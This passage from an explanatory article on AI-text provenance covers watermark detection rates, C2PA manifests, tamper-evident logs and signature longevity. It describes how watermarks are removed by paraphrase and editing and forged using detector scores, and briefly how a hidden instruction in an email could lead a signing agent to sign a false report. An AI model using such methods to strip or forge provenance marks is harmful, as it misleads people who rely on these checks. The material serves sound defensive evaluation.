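Open-ended questions at a high temperature also make watermarks easier to detect. When Sander and colleagues tried TextSeal on a different model, with answers in five languages averaging about 150 tokens and a temperature of 0.7, it detected 63.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. OpenAI's results use a false positive target of 1%, which is ten times looser. Rijo reports that OpenAI detected about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, with substantially lower rates for mathematics.

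False positive rates are better established. Sander and colleagues ran the TextSeal test on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, and the share that tested positive never exceeded the nominal rate. But that share is an average over many different texts. Once a provider has picked a key, each paragraph's score is fixed, so a standard contract clause that happens to score high will score high for everyone who copies it.

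### Documents that are only partly marked

The retailer might have pasted two of the agent's paragraphs into a long report of its own. Suppose the report has 12,000 tokens, of which 400 are marked, each with a probability of 0.5. The marked tokens raise the total score by 200, but the standard deviation for the whole report is 110, so the surplus is less than two standard deviations. Tested alone, the same 400 tokens would score ten standard deviations above chance.

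TextSeal's detector therefore also searches for marked regions. It tries windows of 50 tokens, 100, 200 and so on, moving each along by half its length, which makes roughly 960 windows in a 12,000-token document. Testing more windows makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance, so the software multiplies the lowest window p-value by the number of windows tried. It also tests the whole document and combinations of up to five regions, then takes the lowest of the three resulting p-values and multiplies it by three.

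Sander and colleagues inserted 400-token watermarked answers into unmarked Wikipedia text. Once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens, the whole-document test could not detect the watermark at even a 1% threshold, but the search still gave p-values below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens. When they split the 400 tokens among several places in an 8,000-token document, the search worked with up to three fragments but weakened with five fragments of 80 tokens each.

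Some detectors do not report which part of a text is watermarked. Mistral warns that its tool does not distinguish fully watermarked text from partly watermarked text, and may flag an entire document because one part is watermarked.

### Why a positive result can still be wrong

A p-value of 0.1% doesn't mean that the text has a 99.9% chance of being marked. That chance also depends on how common marked texts are among those tested. Take a school that tests 10,000 essays with a detector that finds 93% of marked texts and has a false positive rate of 0.1%:

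| Marked essays | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 930 | 9 | 99% |
| 100 | 93 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 48% |

If only ten students used the model, about half of the students the test flags would not have used it. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test would raise about 100 false alarms, and more than nine in ten accusations would be wrong. Testing every essay for five companies' marks would multiply the false alarms by nearly five.

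A stricter threshold solves much of this for long texts. At one in a million, the school would expect a false alarm in about one in a hundred batches of essays, and a 400-token essay with plenty of free word choice could still pass. So the p-value is more useful than a yes or no. Xiang Li of the textGrain team told 樊 that a watermark can only provide a lead for further checking, and can't show how much of a text came from a person and how much from AI.

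### Editing, paraphrase and translation

With a three-token window, changing one token spoils its own score and the scores of the next three tokens, because their windows now contain a different token. Replacing 10% of the tokens at random disconnects about 34% of the scores from the key, and replacing 25% disconnects about 68%.

According to 樊, OpenAI found that replacing 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Meta and the University of Maryland in which word substitution did less damage. The experiments used answers averaging 360 tokens and a 0.1% threshold. Random word replacements hid a two-key Gumbel-max watermark in 6.7% of answers when they covered 10% of the text, and in about 27% when they covered 20%.

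The schemes themselves may explain part of the gap. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee worked out how much of a mark has to survive editing before any test can find it in a very long text. Applied loosely to a 10,000-token text where the most likely token has a probability of about 90% at every step, their result implies that the mark must survive at roughly 10% of positions for textGrain and 3% for Gumbel-max. Reaching the 3% figure requires a test that looks for an excess of very high scores instead of adding up all the scores. But the two companies also used different models, texts and ways of choosing replacements, so their experiments can't show how much the scheme matters.

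Paraphrasing weakens a watermark much more. When Milis and colleagues had a small open-weight model rephrase the answers, 82% no longer tested positive for the two-key mark, and 90–95% no longer did for green-list marks. They measured little change in meaning. Translation should be at least as destructive, since it replaces nearly every token and window. Anthropic lists translation as one reason Claude's text may carry no detectable mark. If a watermarked model does the translation, the new text can carry that model's mark instead.

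### Can any watermark survive a determined editor?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that the weakness is unavoidable. They call a watermark strong if nobody can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text, and they proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two premises:

- The editor can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the original request.
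- The editor can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a long enough series of them can turn any good answer into practically any other.

In the proof, an editor starts with a marked answer and keeps making changes, rejecting any that lower its quality. Under the second premise, the text eventually becomes something like a random pick from all good answers, unconnected to the original answer or the key. It will then test positive no more often than unmarked text, which any usable test must rarely flag. The proof works for every scheme, and the editor doesn't need the key or a model as capable as the one that wrote the text.

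*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada et al., 2025) tested both premises. After hundreds of random edits, every text still had traces of its origin, so the edits were far from turning one answer into any other. The best automated judges of quality were right only 77% of the time. The edits removed the watermark in 26% of cases, or 10% once human reviewers had thrown out poor-quality results.

This is good evidence that the theorem doesn't describe what happened with 2025 tools, but it shouldn't reassure providers much. Better models judge and edit text better, and attackers don't have to edit at random, since a single paraphrase worked 82% of the time for Milis and colleagues. The second premise could also fail for requests that have very few good answers, but those answers have too little entropy to carry much of a watermark anyway.

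In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) accept Zhang and colleagues' impossibility theorem and give up on strong watermarks. They require only that a mark survive when a long enough stretch of the text is unchanged. The theorem does not rule out such weak watermarks, which can still identify text that people copy without trying to disguise it.

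### Forged marks

A watermark can also appear in text that the model didn't write. Someone might forge one to blame a provider for a defamatory paragraph, or to fake evidence that a document complies with a marking rule. The simplest way is to edit text that is already marked. Changing a name or adding or removing a "not" can reverse the meaning of a paragraph while leaving almost all of its scores intact, so a positive result doesn't show that the model wrote any particular sentence.

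Adding a watermark to human-written text is much harder without access to a detector. Milis and colleagues succeeded in at most 0.4% of attempts across four watermarks. They also tried methods that learn a watermark's pattern from a large collection of marked text. Those methods forged marks on most texts when the window was two tokens long, but on at most 3% when it was three.

A watermark is much easier to forge when the detector shows the score of every token. With those scores, forgery succeeded in up to 56% of attempts against Gumbel-max and 79% against a green list, compared with at most 1.1% when the detector gave only a yes or no. The yes-or-no answer was more useful for removing a watermark than for forging one. It raised the success of paraphrasing against the two-key watermark from 82% to 93%.

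### Who can run a test

Fear of such misuse is the usual reason for keeping detectors private. OpenAI also cites missed watermarks and false positives. Rijo reports that the company grants access case by case to approved researchers and expert organizations, who learn only whether the text has OpenAI's mark, not who requested it or what the prompt was. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organizations, along with some companies that need to check their own Claude output. Most people therefore can't test for Claude's mark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

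The accountant fits none of Anthropic's categories, though the retailer might. She can use Mistral's detector, which has been open to everyone since 2 December 2026 through a web page and an API, but it will only help if the report came from one of Mistral's products.

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise that would let other providers offer public detection too. The model uses two keys equally often, and the provider publishes one. Anyone can run a weaker test with the public key, while the provider keeps the full test for disputed cases. In a passage of 200 marked tokens that each had a probability of 0.5, each key produced about half the tokens, so the passage scores about 250 under either key. A forger who can see only the public key might raise the public score to 300 but would leave the private score at 200. The average is 250 in both cases, but the forged passage has a gap of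 100 between its two scores. To judge whether a gap is too large, the provider swaps the two scores of randomly chosen tokens, repeats this thousands of times, and checks how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large.

Their results are less reassuring than this example. The check caught most crude forgeries, but a careful forger who had the public scores and stopped early enough to keep the gap small still succeeded in up to 45% of attempts. A yes-or-no public detector added little risk, so it is more defensible to release. Splitting the key also doesn't address OpenAI's other worry, because a public test would still let any school run the 10,000-essay exercise above with nobody there to explain the false alarms.

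### Public tests without a secret key

Fairoze and colleagues describe two further problems with any test that relies on the provider's secret key. A hospital that wants to know whether AI wrote a medical summary has to send the summary to the provider. If a court case depends on whether a company's model wrote something, the company is testing itself. Publishing the key would solve both problems but would also let anyone watermark any text. *DHMark* (2026) distinguishes public detection, where anyone can run the test, from public verifiability, where anyone can run the test but only the issuer can create text that passes.

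Fairoze and colleagues achieve the second by hiding a digital signature in the wording:

1. The model writes an opening block of ordinary text, and the software hashes it and signs the hash with a private key.
2. The software adds error-correcting redundancy to the signature and scrambles the result into a string of random-looking bits.
3. For each bit, the model drafts the next block of tokens. If the hash of the block gives the wrong bit, the model drafts it again.
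4. To test a text, anyone can hash the blocks, recover the signature and check it against the opening block with the public key.

When the wording allows no choice and a block can't produce the right bit, the model writes the block anyway, and the detector later uses the redundancy to correct the error. A forger would have to break the signature scheme or copy a long stretch of genuine output, which essentially eliminates false positives and the base-rate problem they cause.

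The scheme needs a long text, and small edits can break it. Each bit takes two drafts on average, and a signature has hundreds of bits. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) guarantees detection if the text contains an unedited stretch of 2ℓ(1 + s) tokens, where ℓ is the block length and s the number of signature bits. With blocks of ten tokens and a 384-bit signature, that is 7,700 tokens, more than the retailer's report is likely to contain. One inserted word shifts all the later blocks, whereas a Gumbel-max test would lose only a few scores. Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

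Zero-knowledge proofs can partly address the conflict of interest. They prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, so a provider could use one to convince a court that it ran its private test honestly. *DHMark* describes PVMark, which uses these proofs.

### Classifiers that judge style

Style classifiers are the tests that most people can use, and they can flag even unwatermarked text from open-weight models. Their weakness is that they can't guarantee a false positive rate for writing unlike their training samples. A watermark test can, because the keyed numbers are random for any text written without the key. Its false positive rate can therefore be calculated, and is the same whether the author is a novelist or a student writing in a second language.

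*Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an extreme case. Brinsa, a consultant, ran the whole novel in blocks through the classifier Pangram, which attributed 44% of it to AI. This was one informal test of a very unusual book, so it is weak evidence of Pangram's accuracy on modern prose. Fairoze and colleagues expect the general problem to get worse because developers train models to produce text that resembles human writing, which removes the differences a classifier depends on.

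## Attaching signed records to generated files

A watermark stays with the report's words, but it holds very little information. A signed record inside the PDF can hold much more, such as which program made the file, when, and from what earlier version. The accountant can also check the record without asking the provider to run a test. The main standard for these records is C2PA, named after the industry group that publishes it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The group calls the record a manifest, or a Content Credential when writing for the public.

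### How software builds a manifest

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, divides a manifest into three parts. Assertions are statements about the file. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each one, and names the software that assembled the manifest. The claim signature is a digital signature on the claim. Because the claim includes the hashes, one signature protects every assertion from later changes.

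One assertion holds a hash of the file itself, known as the hard binding, so that nobody can move the manifest to a different file unnoticed. But the manifest sits inside the PDF, and adding it would change the hash it contains. The software gets around this as follows:

1. Reserve a gap in the PDF for the manifest.
2. Hash everything outside the gap, and put the result in an assertion along with the gap's position.
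3. Write the other assertions, hash them all and list the hashes in the claim.
4. Sign the claim and write the finished manifest into the gap.

In the specification's example, the hash skips 4,213 bytes starting at byte 9,960. Altering a sales figure outside that gap changes the file's hash. A statement inside the gap can be altered without changing the file's hash, but it will then no longer match its own hash in the claim.

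A manifest for new or edited content must also record whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. C2PA's implementation guidance adds a source type, "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", for media from a generative model.

In a C2PA manifest, the signer vouches only for its own assertions. The claim lists these separately from assertions the signer gathered elsewhere, such as a name that a user typed in. The signature protects both kinds from tampering. The signer also isn't responsible for the accuracy of the author field in the PDF's ordinary metadata, even though the file's hash may cover that field.

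### What the trust list adds

A checker can grade a manifest as well-formed, valid or trusted. A well-formed manifest follows the specification's rules. A valid one also has a correct signature and a certificate that was in force and has not been revoked. A trusted one is valid, and its certificate leads back to an authority the checker accepts, normally one on C2PA's trust list. The checker reports separately whether the file still matches its hard binding.

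The difference between valid and trusted matters because a stranger could issue a certificate in any name and use it to produce a valid manifest. The accountant can also add signers she knows to a private address book, if her software has one. If the retailer signs reports with its own certificate, she could confirm the certificate by phone and accept it from then on. In either case, she learns only who signed and must still check whether the statements are true.

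### One report from creation to export

When a program that supports C2PA edits a file, it writes a new manifest and keeps the old one as an ingredient, the standard's term for earlier material that went into a file. Other programs may leave the old manifest in place or discard it. For the retailer's report, the accountant's checker could find any of the following:

| What happened to the PDF | What the checker reports |
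|---|---|
| The agent's software created and signed it | Trusted signer, matching file hash, AI source type |
| The retailer then corrected a figure in a program without C2PA support, which left the manifest in place | Valid signature, but the file hash does not match |
| The retailer instead made the correction in a program with C2PA support | New signer, matching file hash, original manifest listed as an ingredient |
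| The retailer exported the report again with a program that discards metadata | No manifest |

The mismatch in the second row shows that something changed, but not what. In the third row, the accountant can't recheck the original file's hash, because the new PDF doesn't contain the original bytes. C2PA's explainer says that the editing program instead checks the original file when opening it and stores the result in the new manifest. The accountant therefore has to trust that program's check.

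If the retailer changes the figure in an unsupported program and then opens the PDF in a supported one, the final file will have a matching hash and a trusted signature. Under C2PA, the new signer implicitly vouches for the change. The stored check of the original would show a mismatch, but a checker that displays only the latest manifest would not show it.

### Plain text

A PDF can hold a manifest inside the file, but the covering email is plain text with no separate place for one. Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard defines three methods for text, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements them. An HTML page can contain the manifest or link to it in its header. Source code can include the manifest or its web address in a comment, so the retailer could sign the Python script as a separate file. For unstructured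 text, such as the email, the software converts the manifest into invisible characters and adds them to the end of the text.

These characters, called variation selectors, normally specify which version of the preceding character to display. There are 256, one for each possible value of a byte. A 4,213-byte manifest becomes 4,213 invisible characters, which take up to 17 kilobytes in the common UTF-8 encoding, while the covering note itself would need about 200 bytes.

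Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that this use of variation selectors breaks the Unicode standard's rules for them. They admit that it probably won't disrupt text search or display, unlike many earlier attempts to hide information in control characters. According to the documentation of *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for the method, the specification reserves it for cases where nothing else is feasible.

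Copied text usually loses its record. When the accountant copies a paragraph out of the PDF, she copies the words but not the manifest. Invisible characters can survive copying, but only if she selects the text to the very end and the program she pastes into keeps them. If she then adds a sentence, the hash no longer matches. The EU Code's view that free-form text can't carry metadata is therefore fair in practice.

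### Finding a lost manifest again

C2PA uses durable credentials to recover lost metadata. The software stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and links it to the content through an invisible watermark that contains a reference to the manifest, or through a fingerprint, a set of features that near-identical copies share. Someone with a copy that has lost its metadata can read the watermark or recompute the fingerprint to look up the manifest. Adobe's *Content Credentials for enterprise content* describes a system that uses both methods.

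The recovered manifest describes the original file. If a program has re-saved the PDF, the hard binding will fail, so the accountant still has to compare her copy with the original. Fingerprints need particular care because two drafts with different sales figures could have almost the same fingerprint. Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, from May 2025, added a way to record that software recovered an ingredient's manifest through a link such as a fingerprint, so that later readers can take the weaker connection into account.

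This works better for pictures than for prose. The text watermarks that providers now use identify the provider's key, not a particular document, so they can't lead to the retailer's manifest. A text fingerprint could, but only if somebody stored the manifest and the wording hasn't changed too much.

### Three marks in Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 is a useful test of the standard because several people often edit an Office document at once. C2PA recommends making a manifest only at significant moments, such as creation or export, because signing takes time. A shared Word file has few such moments, and the standard does not yet support simultaneous editing. Microsoft therefore uses three marks, according to its documentation dated 30 November (Microsoft, 2026).

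Files that Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot creates can carry a C2PA credential as long as no user alters them. The credential is the most informative of the three marks because it is signed and records that AI generated the file. The Office provenance marker is just a fixed identifier in the file's XML data, but it stays in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files through editing and co-authoring. The third mark is the underlying model's text watermark, which requires the model provider's detector to read.

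If Copilot had written the retailer's report in Word, the marks would last for different lengths of time:

| Step | C2PA credential | Office marker | Text watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot creates the file | Present | Present | Present |
| Two colleagues edit it | May be lost | Stays | Stays in text they leave alone |
| They convert it to another format | May be lost | May be lost | Stays |
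| Someone copies a page into an email | Lost | Lost | Stays |

The marker that lasts through editing is the vaguest. Microsoft writes that it means AI helped to create or edit the file or some of its content, but also describes it as identifying documents that someone "created or edited using an AI-enabled Office product". By that second description, a person could type a whole report in Word without using AI and still get the marker. Microsoft doesn't mention a signature on the marker, so the accountant should treat it as an unsigned note. Microsoft also points out that none of the three marks records who wrote which paragraph.

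### What Claude's and Mistral's credentials contain

Anthropic attaches C2PA credentials to supported file types that Claude generates, such as PNG and JPEG images. A credential indicates that Claude processed the file, but doesn't establish that Claude wrote its contents. If the retailer's analyst wrote a document and asked Claude to convert it, the result could carry Claude's credential. Anyone can check the credential with the free Claude Content Checker, which is not true of the text watermark.

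Mistral attaches a digital signature and a timestamp to generated files, and its public page or other companies' C2PA tools can read them. Because Vibe can run other companies' models, Mistral's signature identifies the service but not necessarily the model. Customers who run Mistral's software on their own machines sign with their own certificates, so a checker may report their manifests as valid but untrusted even if they followed Mistral's instructions.

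Neither company says its credentials include the user, the prompt or the person who authorized the work. A credential from either company would help the accountant determine whether AI was involved and whether the file has changed. She would still need other evidence that the retailer had allowed the agent to send the file.

### Missing records and false ones

Metadata is easy to lose by accident. Anthropic lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots as causes, and Microsoft adds saving a file in an app that doesn't preserve the metadata. Canto, a company that hosts libraries of images and documents, says its system strips metadata from low-resolution and trimmed copies of videos, and preserves it in Office and other text-based files only case by case. None of the three companies says how often metadata is lost.

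Anyone who treats a missing credential as a sign of human authorship would need to know how often credentials survive. Suppose an accountant receives 100 reports, half of them AI-generated. If 40% of the AI-generated reports still have a credential when they reach her, and none of the human-written ones do, then 80 reports will have no credential. AI will have generated 30 of those 80, so a report without a credential still has a 38% chance of coming from AI. When asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe", because using the standard is optional.

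An intact credential can also contain false information. Canto reports a bug in which one of its AI editing tools writes an incorrect source type into the manifests of some images. A signature check can't detect this error, or a deliberate falsehood from a signer with an accepted certificate. The trust list at least helps someone checking a file identify whom to complain about, and C2PA can remove an authority that keeps certifying dishonest signers.

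### Privacy

The core standard doesn't require the creator's identity, but extensions can add it, and Adobe says its credentials may include it. Ingredients are a less obvious risk because they can contain thumbnails and metadata from earlier versions. The retailer might delete a customer's name from the report and still send the accountant a thumbnail of the page that showed it.

C2PA lets software remove such assertions when a file becomes an ingredient. The new claim must record the removal and the type of assertion removed, so a reader can see that a thumbnail is missing without seeing the picture. Software may not remove the list of actions or the hard binding, because a reader needs them to follow the file's history and check its integrity. Removal therefore protects the retailer only if someone remembers to do it before sending the file and the list of actions contains nothing private.

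### Layers that disagree

Using several marks makes it more likely that one survives, because different events destroy them. Converting a file can remove a credential but leaves the words, and any watermark in them, unchanged. Paraphrasing weakens a watermark but may leave the file's metadata in place. The EU's rules allow some exceptions. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that less robust metadata may be enough in a controlled and closed environment, where software is less likely to strip it.

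The benefit of using both credentials and watermarks depends on how often they disappear together. If credentials survive in 40% of files and watermarks in 60%, and the losses are independent, 76% of files will keep at least one. If every file that loses its watermark has also lost its credential, only 60% will. Pasting a whole report into another company's chatbot for a rewrite could remove both at once.

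Checking several marks also takes more work. IPTC points out that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each AI provider's system, though it expects the Code to enable automated checking by third parties.

A file's credential and watermark can seem to conflict even when both are correct. Suppose the report has a trusted credential from a page-layout program with no mention of AI, but the model provider finds a strong watermark in the text. The retailer may have pasted the agent's paragraphs into a document that a person laid out. If instead the credential records AI use but no watermark is detectable, the report may consist mostly of sales figures, or a person may have written it and used AI only to convert the file. The accountant can rely on the hard binding to check whether the PDF has changed since signing, and on the watermark as evidence about the source of the wording.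 To find out how the text got into the PDF, she would need the retailer's drafts or the agent's logs.

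## Keeping keys, logs and time stamps that can be checked years later

Suppose a dispute over the returned goods reaches court in 2031, and the accountant has to show that the PDF she kept is the one the retailer's agent sent her in 2026. By then the retailer's certificate will have expired, and someone may have stolen its private key. Whether the old signature still counts as evidence depends largely on how the retailer first set up signing.

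### Who can use the key

If the retailer keeps its private key in a file on the agent's server, anyone who breaks into the server can copy it. It is safer to use a hardware security module, a device that creates the key, signs with it internally and never releases it. However, anyone who can send requests to the device can still get a signature. If the agent can send requests without approval or checks, a hidden instruction in a customer's email might lead it to sign a false report. The retailer could have a person approve each signature, or have a separate program check every request against fixed rules.

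The damage from a stolen key also depends on how many reports it signed. If the retailer signs 600 reports a year with the same key, a theft puts all 600 in doubt, while changing the key each month would reduce that to about 50. But changing keys takes work, and losing one can halt signing. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) argues that this burden is why most software teams don't sign their work.

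A short-lived certificate limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. If a certificate lasts two years and the key is stolen at a random time, the thief has an average of one year before the certificate expires. To stop the thief sooner, the retailer has to ask the certificate authority to revoke the certificate. The authority then lists it as withdrawn, but this only helps if the software that verifies signatures checks the list.

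### Nikon's revoked certificates

In August 2025, new firmware for Nikon's Z6 III camera let it sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Nikon intended the service mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode that let him use the camera's own key, without stealing it, to sign pictures the camera hadn't taken. He first got it to sign a picture from a camera without the signing feature, and later an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. In Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, he describes the signed pug picture as an exact digital copy, not a photo of a screen.

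Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. It told customers by email that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Photographers who had never heard of the flaw lost their credentials too. Nikon had little choice, because any camera with the firmware could have signed a false picture at any time since the launch. Giving each camera its own key limits the damage from a stolen key, but not from a flaw that all the cameras share.

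Meanwhile, the false pictures still passed many checks. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the available checking tools did not look up revocations by default, although the code to do so existed. With the lookup turned on, Horshack's pictures failed. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud service. So in September 2025, someone checking these pictures could either accept the pug along with the genuine ones by using the default settings, or reject them all by checking for revocation.

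### An eight-entry Merkle tree

The retailer can also record each signature in a log. The hash chain described earlier would work, but to confirm one entry, the accountant would have to process every entry after it. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle introduced in 1979, avoids this. It hashes entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of the results, until only one hash, called the root, remains.

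We can build one with the toy hash from the earlier example. We combine two hashes by multiplying the left one by 7, adding the right one and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The agent's log now has eight entries, starting with the same three: 5 for "wrote report", 12 for "wrote script" and 20 for "sent email".

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | 5, 12, 20, 8, 3, 17, 9, 26 |
| Groups of two | 14, 16, 5, 23 |
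| Groups of four | 15, 25 |
| Root | 31 |

The retailer signs the root, 31, and gives it to the accountant. To show her that "sent email" is in the log, it sends an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes she needs to get from that entry to the root. Here they are 8, 14 and 25:

- 7 × 20 + 8 = 148, remainder **16**
- 7 × 14 + 16 = 114, remainder **15**
- 7 × 15 + 25 = 130, remainder **31**

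A consistency proof shows that the retailer has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the accountant saved the root when the log had six entries. That root combined the hash of the first four entries (15) with the hash of the next two (5), and 7 × 15 + 5 leaves a remainder of 11. The retailer now sends her 15, 5 and 23. She recomputes the old root, 11, from the first two numbers. She then computes the new root from all three: 7 × 5 + 23 leaves 25, and 7 × 15 + 25 leaves 31. Both calculations use the same 15 and 5, so the first six entries are unchanged. If the retailer had changed "wrote script" from 12 to 13, the first four entries would hash to 22, and the old root would be 27 instead of 11.

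Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A proof for a log of 80 million entries needs 27 hashes, or 864 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, reports proofs of about 3 KB from a prototype with a log of that size. A working proof must also contain the entry and some bookkeeping, which probably explains most of the difference. Crosby and Wallach estimate that a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove the same thing. Their prototype added 1,750 entries per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine made the signatures.

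### Outside witnesses

A Merkle tree, like a hash chain, doesn't stop a dishonest keeper from changing an old entry and recomputing the rest. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a tree-based log for AI agents on personal computers and acknowledges that someone with full control of the machine could rebuild the whole tree. The accountant can detect this only if she, or someone she trusts, saved an earlier root. Crosby and Wallach therefore want anyone who adds an entry to send the signed root to outside auditors immediately, before the log's keeper can persuade that person to help with a cover-up.

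A dishonest retailer could also keep two logs, showing the accountant the root 31 and a tax inspector the root 14, which the tree gives when "wrote script" is 13. Each would receive valid proofs for years. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) points out that the log's keeper must keep up such a lie forever, because each victim will require later roots to agree with earlier ones. If the accountant and the inspector ever compare roots, the retailer's signatures on both will make the deception hard to deny.

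Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness is an independent organisation that keeps the last root it saw, asks for a consistency proof whenever the log grows, and then signs the new root. Suppose there are five witnesses and the accountant accepts only roots signed by at least three. The retailer could get two conflicting roots accepted only if at least one witness signed both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If she requires four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

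Witnesses can't tell whether the log is complete. If the agent never recorded the email, every proof will still succeed.

### Sigstore

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, combines a public log with certificates so short-lived that the signer doesn't need to keep a key. Red Hat used it to sign agent cards, the files in which AI agents describe themselves to other agents:

1. The build system, which assembles the finished software, proves its identity with a login token from the code-hosting service GitHub.
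2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity for a few minutes.
3. The build system signs the card, along with a note of which source code it came from.
4. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature, the certificate and the note.
5. The build system deletes the private key.

Red Hat says this leaves nothing to store in a vault and nothing to leak. That is somewhat optimistic, because the GitHub account replaces the key, and anyone who takes over the account can get valid signatures. These signatures appear in the log, but the account's owner has to watch for them. People who check a signature also need to know which identity to expect, since a stranger can get a Fulcio certificate for their own account. Red Hat's software does compare the signer with an expected source. Even with enforcement turned on,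 though, it is more lenient about a missing signature than a bad one, and accepts cards without a Sigstore signature so that teams can adopt signing gradually.

### Time stamps and expired certificates

A Sigstore certificate expires before almost anyone checks it, and an ordinary certificate expires within a few years. The signature still matches the file after that, but the accountant can no longer be sure when the file was signed. Someone who found the retailer's old key on a discarded server in 2030 could set the computer's clock back to 2026 and sign a new report.

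A trusted time stamp supplies a date that doesn't depend on the retailer's clock. The retailer's software hashes the signature and sends the hash to a time-stamping authority. The authority adds the current time, signs the two together and sends the result back, without seeing the report. The stamp proves that the signature existed by that time, but it doesn't show when the agent wrote the report, which could have been months earlier. For Sigstore signatures, the time comes from the log or from a separate time-stamping service, and the checker confirms that it falls within the few minutes when the certificate was valid. Under C2PA, a checker that finds no time stamp compares the certificate's validity period with today's date, so an unstamped credential fails the check once the certificate expires.

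Time stamps also make revocation less destructive. If a thief copies the retailer's key in June 2027, the authority can revoke the certificate from that date, and a report with a time stamp from March 2027 is still good evidence. The accountant can't rely on an unstamped report that gives a March date, because it might be the thief's work. Time stamps would not have kept the genuine Nikon pictures valid as evidence, because the flaw was there from the start.

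### Signatures that a quantum computer could forge

A time stamp is a signature, and a large enough quantum computer could break the two common types. It could factor the numbers behind RSA or solve the related problem behind elliptic-curve signatures, and so work out a private key from the public one. Nobody has built such a machine, but companies including Microsoft warn that one could appear within five years (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

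Hash functions are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. A quantum computer would cut the work of finding an input for a given SHA-256 hash from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to carry out. The retailer's Merkle tree would therefore remain secure, but the signature on its root could be forged.

In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published two signature standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. ML-DSA is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA is based on hash functions. Both produce larger signatures than elliptic-curve schemes do. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a typical elliptic-curve signature.

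NIST's *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) discourages RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. The 2030 date applies to every approved key size, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. An executive order requires the US government's most important systems to use the new signatures by the end of 2031. These rules don't apply to the retailer. Even federal agencies are behind. In October, auditors found that none of the 24 they examined had fully addressed three basic preparations, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

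### The findings of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-DSA than earlier attacks do. Breaking even the smallest version would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The group expects the attack to improve, but advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort.

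On 2 December, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed a separate set of discoveries affecting cryptography already in wide use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, urged operators of classified and military networks to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind the affected cryptography, and that these do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards and wants organisations to speed up the transition.

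Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government won't identify the weak systems. The accountant therefore can't tell whether the signature on her PDF is affected. These announcements give her no reason to reject the signature today, but they make it risky to assume it will stay reliable until 2030.

### Stamping old records again

With encryption, the main worry is that someone will copy secret data now and decrypt it later. With signatures, it is that someone will forge a record later and give it an old date. Replacing the retailer's keys protects its future reports but doesn't help the accountant prove that an RSA signature from 2026 is genuine. For that, she needs evidence that it existed before anyone could forge it:

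1. Gather the PDF, its signature, the certificates, the revocation information and the first time stamp.
2. Check that all of them are still valid.
3. Hash everything together with a strong hash function.
4. Get a new time stamp on that hash from an authority that signs with a post-quantum method.

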